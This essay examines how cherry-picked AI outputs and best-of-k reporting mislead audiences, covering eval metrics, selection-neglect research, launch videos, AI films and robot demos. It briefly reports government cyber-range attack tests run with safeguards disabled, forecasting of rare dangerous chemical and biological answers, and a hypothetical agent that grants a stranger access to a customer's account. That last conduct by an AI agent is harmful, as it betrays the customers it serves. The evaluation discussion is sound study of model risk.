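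### Which number suits which use

The best attempt is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a success and safely discard the failures. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are the clearest case, because the computer can pick out one correct proof from 1,000 attempts and nobody needs to read the other 999. Software comes close if the tests are good, but weak tests let wrong programs through. The success rate still affects the cost of running the system, because a system that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to get one success.

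Pass@20 means much less for the business tasks in Thinkingbox. A shop can't issue a refund 20 times and keep the best one, since each attempt changes real records. To choose among 20 attempts, it would need a safe copy of its systems to run them in and some way to tell which one was right.

**The average attempt** is a suitable measure for ordinary use, in which a person asks once and decides what to do with the answer. Someone who gives 100 varied requests to a system with a 66.5% success rate should expect about 67 good answers, whether the failures are scattered or concentrated on certain tasks. The average doesn't measure how much retrying helps, as the comparison of Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra shows, so pass@2 or pass@3 is a useful addition for anyone willing to retry.

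Success on every attempt matters for work that runs unattended. The number of attempts that must all succeed, k, depends on how often the job runs before somebody checks it. For a job that runs once a day with a monthly check, k is 30. A system with a 90% success rate has a 4% chance of getting through the month without a failure, and one with a 99% rate has a 74% chance. A 95% chance requires a success rate of about 99.8%.

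Even pass^k is too generous for this purpose, partly because it measures repeated attempts at the same task. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the Thinkingbox tasks on all 20 attempts, but its chance of solving all of 20 different tasks chosen at random would be about 0.03% (0.665^20). A business can improve those odds by giving an agent only the jobs it has done reliably. But 20 successes in a row are not strong evidence of the 99.8% success rate that the monthly job requires, because an agent with an 86% success rate on a task would pass 20 tests in a row about 5% of the time.

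The pass^k metric also counts all failures equally. An agent that stops and asks for help is marked as failing, and so is one that gives a stranger access to a customer's account. A company choosing between two such agents would want to know how each one fails as well as how often.

### When one success is enough to cause harm

Reporting the best attempt is the cautious choice mainly in risk assessments. If a model can help somebody break into a company's network, a low success rate is limited reassurance, because the attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. The calculation is less accurate for real attacks, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

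Official evaluators therefore try to measure the most that a model can do, and the better ones report how many attempts that took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks for practising attacks. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

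Newer models have since done far better on a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a cyber range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

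Reporting the count lets readers judge how precise the result is. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Twelve out of twelve could still come from a system that succeeds about 80% of the time, and ten failures out of ten don't rule out a success rate of 25%. The last case is the most worrying for a risk assessment, because a reader can easily take "no successes" to mean the model can't do the task.

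A test with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 100,000 answers, on average. A test of 1,000 answers would miss this about 99% of the time, but a million answers after release would contain about ten cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such cases from a small test. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a bad answer, called its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether it produced one. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the highest values rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. If p is the worst prompt's probability, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log(p)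 by roughly the same fraction.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

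The researchers tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their test of the single worst prompt, 72% of predictions across all settings were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

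A factor of ten is a wide margin, and because each forecast is based on only ten points, a different set of test prompts can change the result. The forecasts also assume that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test. An attacker who rewrites the request after every refusal violates that assumption and could find a weakness much sooner than forecast.

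## What a viewer can conclude from a hand-picked example

The formulas so far start from a success rate and give the chance of a good result. Someone watching a demonstration has seen a good result and wants to know the success rate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, the viewer multiplies the odds they gave to two explanations beforehand by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

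Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to be weak, with a 5% success rate on a task, or strong, with a 50% rate. If the presenter makes one attempt and it succeeds, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the strong system, because a strong system succeeds ten times as often. The viewer should then be 91% sure that the system is strong. If the presenter instead makes 50 attempts and shows one that worked, the odds are only 1.08 to 1, because a strong system is practically certain to succeed at least once in 50 attempts and a weak one has a 92% chance. The viewer should then be only 52% sure that the system is strong, even though the video may look the same.

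| Attempts behind the success | Odds in favour of the strong system | Belief that the system is strong, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 7.7 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 25 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 50 | 1.08 to 1 | 52% |

The number of attempts has to include attempts at other prompts. If a presenter tries 20 prompts once each and shows one that worked, the label "first try" is true, but a weak system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding on at least one of the 20. The odds that the system is strong rather than weak are then about 1.6 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 if the presenter had tried only one prompt.

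Several examples can be strong evidence if the presenter fixed the prompts in advance. Eight successes on eight such prompts, each the best of ten attempts, favour the strong system over the weak one by about 1,500 to 1. But if the presenter tried 100 prompts and showed eight successes, the weak system could easily have produced them, since it would succeed at least once in ten attempts on about 40 of the 100.

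### When the number of attempts is unknown

Most viewers don't know how many attempts the presenter made, so they have to allow for several possibilities. For each system, they should average the probability of seeing a success over those possibilities, and only then compare the two systems.

If a viewer thinks it equally likely that the presenter made one attempt or 50, the odds that the system is strong are only 1.5 to 1. That is much closer to the 1.08 to 1 for 50 attempts than to the 10 to 1 for a single attempt. A weak system would seldom succeed in a single attempt, so if the system is weak, there is a 95% chance that the success came from 50 attempts. Even a viewer who is 90% sure that the presenter made a single attempt, and gives a 10% chance to 50, should reduce the odds from 10 to 1 to 4 to 1.

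If the presenter always keeps trying until something works and never mentions the number of attempts, a viewer is exactly as likely to see a success from an unreliable system as from a reliable one, because any system that can do the task at all will eventually produce a success.

### What "10 tries" can mean

A published count of attempts helps only if the audience also knows how the presenter decided when to stop. The label "10 tries" on GPT-2's unicorn story could mean that the presenter generated ten samples and picked the best, or kept generating until the tenth was good enough.

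- The presenter decided to make ten attempts and showed the best. At least one was good, which favours the strong system by 2.5 to 1.
- The presenter stopped at the first good result, which was the tenth. The first nine attempts all failed, which would be very surprising for a system that succeeds half the time. This favours the weak system by 32 to 1.

So the same label should make one viewer more confident and another much less confident, because they learn different things about the other nine attempts. If the presenter reported that exactly one of the ten attempts was good, the odds would again be 32 to 1 for the weak system. If eight of the ten were good, the odds would be almost 28 million to 1 for the strong system. A presenter who wants to be informative should publish the number of successes as well as the number of attempts.

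### What the example still proves

A genuine success proves that the output is possible, at least with that prompt and whatever help the presenter gave. It is stronger evidence of ability when a system without that ability would be unlikely to produce the same output. A program that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so one correct answer picked from those ten doesn't show ability. No realistic number of random guesses would produce a working program of 100 lines. A working program of that length is therefore good evidence that the system can write one, although showing only the best of 50 attempts can make the system look far more dependable than it is.

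A viewer who knows the number of attempts can also work out a minimum plausible success rate. If the true rate were below about 0.1%, a presenter would have less than a 5% chance of getting even one success in 50 attempts. By the same standard, the minimum is about 0.5% for ten attempts and 5% for one. These rates are low, but they may still be newsworthy for a task that no system had done before.

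### Why silence should count against the presenter

Economists have argued that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. In the sales model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year in a paper on warranties and the disclosure of product quality.

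In a hypothetical market, five AI companies have systems with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and each company can publish its true rate or keep quiet. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 50%. This hurts the two best companies, so they publish. Buyers then know that the silent companies average 30%, which gives the company at 50% a reason to publish. The remaining two average 20%, so the company at 30% publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can correctly conclude from its silence that it is the worst. The same reasoning applies to attempt counts. A presenter whose system succeeded on the first try has a strong reason to mention it, so a success shown without an attempt count probably took more than one try.

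The argument works only if the presenter has the figure, can publish it easily and can't lie about it, and if buyers know all this. AI demonstrations often don't meet these conditions. A film crew may not have counted its takes, people disagree about what makes a story a success, and outsiders can rarely check a published count. Not reporting how many takes a video needed is therefore weaker evidence than not reporting a benchmark score, because benchmark software normally records every run.

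Buyers also have to be suspicious enough, and experiments suggest that many are not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a game in which one player has private information and can reveal or withhold it, and another player has to act on what they learn. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the others to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

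In the example of the five companies, credulous buyers would stop the process early by continuing to assume 50% for every silent company. The companies at 30% and 10% would then never publish, and buyers would overrate their systems by 20 and 40 percentage points. A column on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, a site for economic research, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

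### How people judge selected evidence

Psychologists and economists use the term selection neglect for treating chosen evidence as if nobody had chosen it. Mutual fund advertising is a close parallel to AI demonstrations. A company with dozens of funds will usually have a few with excellent recent returns, if only by luck, and can advertise those. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. If companies had picked funds to advertise at random, the median would have been around the 50th.

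Koehler and Mercer then ran two experiments to test how people respond to such advertisements. Both novice investors and financial professionals took the advertised returns as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. For a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the mistake, although people's skill at statistical reasoning also mattered. They concluded that people generally understand selection but tend not to think about the results they can't see.

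*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this more directly by telling participants exactly how the selection worked and requiring them to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others if there were fewer than three. In the main comparison, 74 people saw only these numbers. Another 38 also saw a stand-in for each missing number, 70 for a low one and 130 for a high one, so both groups had the same information.

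In one round, the numbers on the screen were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Someone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that both missing numbers were low. Low numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. The median answer was 110 among people who saw the stand-ins and 120 among those who didn't.

Across the eight rounds, selection moved people's estimates on average about half of the way from the correct answer to the answer that ignores the missing numbers (40% to 60%, depending on the statistical method). But 87% of the participants who answered consistently either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. If people watching AI demonstrations split in the same way, most viewers either discount a video properly or take it as an ordinary result.

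Enke concludes that, for many participants, the missing numbers never came to mind. Most could do the arithmetic, since almost 80% gave the right average for high or low numbers when he asked them directly. People also ignored missing numbers that the computer had left out at random, and they neglected selection more when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were just as easy to work out. A one-line hint to pay attention to the missing numbers reduced the average neglect from 50% to 30%, and the median from 50% to 10%. A caption such as "best of 40 attempts" might therefore help many viewers just by reminding them of the other 39.

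The evidence on whether people learn from their mistakes is less clear. Repeated feedback made players more sceptical in the disclosure game, but in Enke's experiment, people who did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each round neglected selection just as much as other participants. Experience on the job may not be enough either. In a study of police officers' beliefs about crime, González, De Martini and colleagues report that neither extra information nor unbiased advice eliminated selection neglect. They also warn that selection neglect can reinforce itself when past predictions determine which data people collect next.

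None of these experiments used AI outputs, and no published experiment appears to have shown people hand-picked outputs from an AI system and measured how far they overestimate its success rate, so the size of the effect for AI is a guess. Enke expects selection to be much harder to correct for in real life than in his deliberately simple task, and people watching a product video don't even know how the company chose it. But many people distrust advertising, and anyone can try a public chatbot a few times and see its failures. Neglecting selection probably does the most harm before the company releases the system, when people can't try it themselves.

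### When selection helps an expert

An audience that knows how the presenter chose an example can sometimes learn more from it than from a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that this depends on how the results vary.

In the earlier example, where story scores follow a bell curve, a single random story is typically about 10 points off the system's average. The best of ten is typically about 15 points above that average, but it varies less from one set of ten to the next, with a standard deviation of about 6. It varies less because high scores on a bell curve become rare very quickly. An expert who knows the presenter made ten attempts can subtract 15 and get a better estimate of the average than one random story would give.

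Selection has the opposite effect when a few results are far better than the rest. On an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the best of ten results varies about a quarter more than a single result. Di Tillio and colleagues show in the 2018 version of their paper that an evaluator then always loses from selection. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Choosing the best result from it raises the score by a fixed amount and changes nothing else. An expert can subtract that amount exactly, so the presenter spends resources on the extra attempts and gains nothing. Such a presenter would do better to commit to disclosing the number of attempts or to making no extra ones.

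The expert's benefit depends on knowing the number of attempts. If the expert assumes ten and the presenter made 100, the estimate of the system's average will be about 10 points too high, an error larger than the gain in precision. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the number tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected result can still be better than a random one. Selection can help even an evaluator who doesn't know it happened, if that person was strongly inclined to reject. The flattering evidence leads them to accept some bad systems, but it can also keep them from rejecting a larger number of good ones.

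When results are pass or fail, selection can help an expert judge a system on a very hard task. Suppose the expert wants to know whether a system succeeds 5% of the time or 0.1% of the time. A single attempt will nearly always fail in both cases, so it usually provides very little evidence. If the presenter promises to make 50 attempts and report whether any of them worked, the better system has a 92% chance of at least one success and the worse one only 5%. The same procedure would be almost useless for distinguishing a 5% system from a 50% one, where a single attempt would be much more informative.

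## People choosing the output: text, images, video and product launches

People select much of the AI-made text, imagery and video that reaches a large audience. They write a prompt, generate several outputs, discard the poor ones, then rewrite the prompt and generate again. Once they have enough good material, they edit, arrange and publish it, sometimes with a note about the method. Makers often reveal how many outputs they generated but not how many they kept, sometimes weeks after the audience has formed an opinion.

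### An article made from eight essays

On 8 September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and had given it an opening passage to continue. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran the prompts and generated eight essays. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned the piece, then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking, according to *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

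Splicing is a stronger form of selection than choosing the best essay. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of eight essays is about 1.4 standard deviations better than the average one. An editor who splices can take the best of eight versions of each paragraph. Suppose each essay has nine paragraphs whose quality varies independently, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of nine paragraphs has a standard deviation of only 5 points (15/√9), so the best whole essay is about 7 points above average. The spliced article is about 21 points above average. The real advantage is smaller, because paragraphs in one essay share a style and an argument, and the editor has to make the pieces fit. But GPT-3 didn't write the spliced article in any of its eight attempts, and some of the article's coherence is the editor's work.

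The *Guardian* disclosed its method on the day of publication in a note beneath the text, which gave the prompt and said that editors had combined eight essays. The newspaper didn't publish the essays or list the edits. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) argued the same day that this omission made it hard to tell how much credit belonged to GPT-3, and that the editors had probably thrown away a lot of incomprehensible text. Porr later told Smith, an editor at *California* magazine, that all the content came from GPT-3, "but not verbatim".

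Fontanella-Khan replied that editors treat human writers the same way, and that running any one of the essays would have been fine but would have lost the variety of the others. She called the piece representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". That is a fair description of a spliced article and a good defence of it as journalism, but it doesn't fit the headline. Many readers wanted to find out whether GPT-3 could write unaided, which readers of an ordinary column don't ask about the columnist. She thought that running all eight essays would have been too much, but a link to about 4,000 words of raw output would have settled the question, and OpenAI had already published far more raw text from GPT-2.

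### Images, and the prompts behind them

In January 2021, OpenAI introduced DALL·E, a model that makes images from written captions, and explained how it chose the images it displayed. For each caption in the main displays, the model made 512 images, a second model called CLIP ranked them by how well they matched the caption, and OpenAI showed the top 32. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) states that nobody picked images by hand, except for the thumbnails and standalone images outside the displays. A research paper published a month later, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), compares DALL·E with earlier systems using the single best image of 512.

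If CLIP judged quality perfectly and quality followed a bell curve, the 32 displayed images would average about two standard deviations above DALL·E's ordinary output, and the best of 512 would be about three above. CLIP is an imperfect judge, so the real gain was smaller, but OpenAI wrote that the ranking could have a "dramatic impact" on quality. Readers who saw the label "top 32 of 512" knew the size of the pool and the rule for choosing from it, but not how the team had settled on the wording of the captions it gave DALL·E. Wording mattered because, for scenes with several objects, OpenAI reported that a caption could work while others with the same meaning often produced no correct images.

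Google's image model Parti made only 16 images per prompt, which a program then ranked. But many of its showpiece images came from a longer process, which *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes in a passage headed "Growing a Cherry Tree". Someone tried an idea, looked at the results, changed the prompt and tried again, pushing the idea further when the images were good and rephrasing when they weren't.

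The worked example is a sloth in a cowboy hat and kilt, holding a quarterstaff, and a Volkswagen van with a cityscape painted on it. Parti handled the sloth and the van fairly well as separate prompts. When the team combined them, the best image was technically correct but cut off most of the van, and the worst was a confused mess. When the team specified where the sloth should stand, Parti produced cartoons with the city behind the van instead of on it. The team then asked for flowers on the van, and Parti produced a convincing photograph that matched the prompt.

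The team had changed the prompt to suit what Parti could do, so somebody who saw only the final prompt and its image would conclude that Parti does what people ask. A label such as "best of 16" would have been true but left out most of the selection.

The Parti paper reasonably argues that designers and artists would work the same way, but concedes that most people's prompts would be much simpler. It also includes a long list of failures. When the team asked for ten red apples, the eight highest-ranked images in one batch contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6. A less scrupulous presenter could have shown only the second image as proof that Parti can count to ten. The list was especially useful because Google didn't release the model for readers to try.

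### Films and advertisements

AI video makers have been more willing than most to say how much they threw away.

| Work | Generated | Kept | Generated for each one kept | Who gave the figures, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Air Head*, short film, 2024 | "hundreds" of clips | about 90 seconds | about 300 by length (a guess) | Its post-production lead, in an interview after release |
| "The Hardest Part", music video, 2024 | about 700 clips | about 55 clips | 13 by clip, 58 by length | Its director, around release |
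| Kalshi advertisement, 2025 | 300–400 clips | 15 clips | 20–27 | Its maker, within days |
| Coca-Cola holiday advertisement, 2025 | over 70,000 clips | not given | unknown | The company, the same day |
| *Hell Grind*, first 25 minutes, 2026 | 16,181 clips | 253 shots | 64 | The company, around the premiere |
| *Catacombs*, short film, 2026 | 3,229 shots | not given | unknown | Its director, in an interview |

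The ratios aren't directly comparable, because some are based on clips and others on minutes. Paul Trillo, who directed "The Hardest Part" with OpenAI's video generator Sora, used about one clip in 13. But he also trimmed the clips he kept, so 230 minutes of generated footage became a video of almost four minutes, according to fxguide's *1st SORA music video, How SORA is evolving & guessing possible pricing*.

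The best-known ratio of generated footage to finished film, 300 to 1 for *Air Head*, is also the least reliable. Three people at Shy Kids, a Toronto production company, made this film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head when only a few invited teams had access to Sora. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg, who ran post-production, gave the ratio but warned that his maths was bad. He also remembered "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each. Even 900 clips of 20 seconds would total five hours, which is 200 times the length of the film.

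The effects work matters more than the exact ratio. Sora sometimes drew a face on the balloon or made it the wrong colour, and the team fixed this in After Effects. Many clips looked like slow motion, so the team sped them up. They also graded the colour and enlarged every shot from a low resolution. In one prominent shot, the man chases his head across a courtyard. *Remember the ballon head Sora video*, in Tom's Guide, describes how Sora had produced a red balloon and a man who still had a head, and the team painted out the head and recoloured the balloon. Tom's Guide had believed the clips were shown as Sora generated them, and thought the lack of transparency reflected badly on OpenAI.

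A viewer of that shot learned less about Sora than they would have from an unedited best-of-300 clip, which Sora would at least have produced itself. Once an editor has painted out a head, the shot no longer proves that Sora could produce it in any number of attempts. Trillo's video is better evidence in this respect, because he adjusted the colour and built two transitions by hand but left nearly everything else as Sora generated it.

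Cederberg estimated that when he asked Sora for a camera pan, he would get it about six times out of ten. A usable shot has to meet several such requirements at once, which helps to explain why makers discard so much. If each requirement were met independently 60% of the time, 13% of clips would be usable with four requirements (0.6^4) and 1.7% with eight.

The Kalshi advertisement of June 2025 was an easier task. Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on events, hired the filmmaker P.J. Accetturo to make something "unhinged" for the basketball finals. The 30-second advertisement is a series of unrelated jokes, including a farmer in a pool of eggs, so no character had to look the same in two shots. *From Alligators to Aliens* (Kurko, 2025) describes how Accetturo wrote the script with chatbots, had Gemini turn it into detailed prompts, fed them to Google's video generator Veo 3 and edited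 the clips himself. He needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips.

Accetturo, an experienced user, kept one in every 20 to 27 clips he generated with Veo 3 for the Kalshi advertisement. He published this himself, along with many of the prompts, which was useful to people considering Veo 3 at the time. Kalshi put the cost of prompting at under $2,000, according to NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash*, or less than about $130 per finished clip. Accetturo cautioned that the low cost "doesn't mean anyone can do it".

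Coca-Cola's figure is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The company released an AI-generated holiday advertisement in November 2025. In a making-of video released later that day, two narrators said that five AI specialists had worked through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025) describes the specialists as sorting through the clips, while Creative Bloq's *Coca-Cola's AI ad just ruined Christmas... again* quotes the video as saying that the team had to "churn out and carefully refine" them. The total may therefore include refined versions of existing clips as well as fresh attempts.

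That number of clips is possible. It would mean about 470 per specialist per day, or one every 77 seconds over ten hours. Nobody could have refined that many with much care, so most were probably automatic variations that someone glanced at and rejected. Coca-Cola didn't reveal how many clips ended up in the 60-second spot, so the share it used can't be calculated. About 100 people worked on the campaign, not just the five specialists, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in Futurism's *Santa Pause* (2025).

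Coca-Cola had been accused of cutting corners with AI, and it seems to have cited the 70,000 clips as proof of effort, since discarding so many makes a production sound painstaking. A company selling the video generator would have an incentive to play the number down. Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, defended the advertisement by saying its craftsmanship was ten times better than the year before. In November 2026 the company returned to a holiday campaign showing family and friends enjoying the season (Kelly, 2026, *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*).

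*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy film from May 2026, is more informative because the seller of the software gave the number of generations as well as the number of shots. Higgsfield, an AI video platform in San Francisco, had a team of 15 make the film to test whether AI could sustain a whole feature. The first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations and contain 253 shots, Screen Daily reports. Alex Mashrabov, the chief executive, admitted that scenes with several characters were still difficult and that some shots took hundreds of iterations. He compared the process to a slot machine, as Cederberg had done with Sora two years earlier.

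Higgsfield was less careful about the setting. It showed the film at a side event in Cannes during the festival, but according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, even the *Wall Street Journal* suggested that the film had premiered at the festival itself.

One filmmaker can also work at this scale alone. Dean (2026) reports in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* that Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* with 3,229 generations over 242 hours. He averaged one generation every four and a half minutes, including everything else he did in those hours.

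### Filmmakers always shoot more than they use

People usually defend these ratios by saying that discarding footage is normal in filmmaking. *Mad Max: Fury Road* (2015) was cut from about 480 hours of footage, roughly 240 times its length, and is not generally considered deceptive. Cederberg said that Shy Kids edited *Air Head* like a documentary, gathering a lot of footage and finding a story in it.

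The defence is sound when *Hell Grind* is judged as a film. The audience gets everything it was promised, and a scene is no less funny because the director threw away 60 versions of it. Choosing well is a large part of a director's skill, so a person and a generator together can produce films at this standard. *Hell Grind* is direct evidence for a studio that wants to know whether AI can help it make a feature.

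The defence fails when somebody presents the film as evidence of what the generator does. Viewers don't treat *Fury Road* as a test of the camera, which recorded whatever was in front of it on every take. Many discarded AI clips, however, fail to show what the prompt asked for, which is the generator's job. Anyone who buys a generator will pay for those failures. Computing took $400,000 of *Hell Grind*'s budget of about $500,000. If the rest of the film needed generations at the same rate as the first 25 minutes, that is roughly $6.50 per generation and $400 per finished shot.

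Even at a ratio of 64 to 1, more than one clip in 64 may have been good, because directors reject acceptable clips while looking for better ones. A few very hard shots can also take up much of the total, so makers could tell buyers more about the tool by publishing the median number of generations per shot alongside the average. A handful of shots that took 500 attempts would raise the average but barely change the median.

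### Launch videos

On 6 December 2023, Google launched its Gemini models with a video in which a person draws, gestures and moves objects on a table while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. Google disclosed in a notice at the start that it had shortened the sequences. According to Kelley Drye's *Google unlists Gemini video after NAD inquiry*, viewers had to click to expand the video's description to read that Google had also reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. A link led to a blog post about how Google had made the demonstration.

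According to the blog post, Google's staff had given Gemini still images from the footage along with written prompts. In the video, for example, a hand silently makes the gestures for rock, paper, scissors and Gemini names the game. The staff had actually shown the model pictures of all three gestures together, with a question and a hint that it was a game. Recognising a game from three chosen stills and a hint is much easier than following a live video and deciding when to speak.

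Google replied to critics that the prompts and answers were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what developers might build. Even if the prompts and answers were real, the editing misled viewers by making the exchange look like a live conversation. Reporting the number of attempts would not have corrected that impression.

In March 2024 Cognition, a software start-up, introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer. One launch video followed Devin through a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. A month later Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job posting. The client had asked for instructions for running an existing image-recognition program on a rented server. Devin instead ran the program itself, and spent part of its time fixing errors in files it had created. Brown did the task in a little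 over half an hour, while the times visible in the video suggested Devin had taken many hours.

Cognition also published a benchmark result at launch, in which Devin resolved just under 14% of a set of real software faults, far more than earlier systems. This result was a much better guide than the video to what a customer should expect. The following January, the research group Answer.AI reported testing Devin on 20 tasks of its own, with 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results.

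### Cars, robots and the people helping them

Physical demonstrations let a presenter hide human help as well as failed takes. In October 2016 Tesla posted a video of a car driving itself from a house to the company's offices and parking. It opened with a message that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and wasn't doing anything. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the team had made a 3D map of the route in advance. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016.

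So the filmed drive may have been just as the message described, but viewers didn't know that the car had a detailed map of this one route, or how many runs had needed a driver. Either fact would have lowered a reasonable estimate of how well the car would drive on an ordinary street.

When a humanoid robot has hidden human help, it often comes from a remote operator, who moves the robot by wearing sensors or holding controllers. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a hand at the edge of the frame that seemed to be making the same movements, and Musk added in a follow-up post that Optimus couldn't yet do this on its own. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in California. People remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, and at least one robot told a guest who asked that a human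 was assisting it.

Remote operation is a legitimate way to show that a robot's hardware can do a job. If a person can fold a shirt through the robot's hands, the hands are good enough, and the recorded movements are useful for training the software, but the demonstration isn't evidence that the software can fold a shirt. In October 2025, staff at 1X remotely controlled everything the company's Neo household robot did for a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and the company told her so. Even with people in control, loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. Buyers would have to accept that remote staff might sometimes operate the robot in their homes.

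Some robot companies have responded to suspicions of staging by releasing long, uncut videos. In June 2025 Figure, a Californian company, released a continuous hour-long video of its robot picking up packages and turning them so that a scanner could read the labels. It reported that the robot took about four seconds per package on average and placed the label correctly about 95% of the time. That works out to roughly 900 packages and 45 mistakes, which viewers could check by counting.

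Choosing the best of several hours like this would inflate the result very little, because an average over 900 packages varies little. If each package independently has a 95% chance of being handled correctly, the hourly rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the best of ten hours would be only about one point better than usual. A ten-second clip is much easier to inflate this way.

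The calculation assumes that every hour is alike, but choosing the hour matters more if the robot jams or overheats on some days. The company still chooses the task, the lighting, the packages and the particular robot. An operator could also be controlling the robot out of shot, so viewers have to take the company's word that it is working alone.

At a live public event, a company can't choose which moments people see. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took two hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes. Spectators saw robots fall and break down, which promotional videos seldom show, so the event gave a much better idea of how reliable these machines were. But the engineers had prepared for one kind of movement on a known road, and handlers ran beside the robots to help. Finishing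 a race is also poor evidence of the skills a humanoid robot would need in a house or factory.

### How advertising law treats demonstrations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertisements that mislead reasonable consumers, including through implied claims. Advertisers must have evidence for their claims, both stated and implied, before running an ad. If an ad would lead reasonable viewers to think the product usually works as shown, a company with 50 failed takes and one good one can't defend the ad by saying the good take is real.

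The leading legal case on product demonstrations concerns television commercials that Colgate-Palmolive ran around 1960, in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper clean just after someone applied Rapid Shave cream. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it, and real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking before it could be shaved. Colgate argued that real sandpaper looked like plain paper on television. In 1965 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that advertisers can't present an undisclosed mock-up as actual proof of a claim. The Court said they could still use mashed potato in place of ice cream under hot studio lights, as long as they didn't use it to prove something about the ice cream.

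That distinction applies to AI video. Shy Kids could freely recolour a balloon in a film meant to entertain, but if a company used the same shot as proof of what its generator produces, the recolouring would look much more like the plexiglass.

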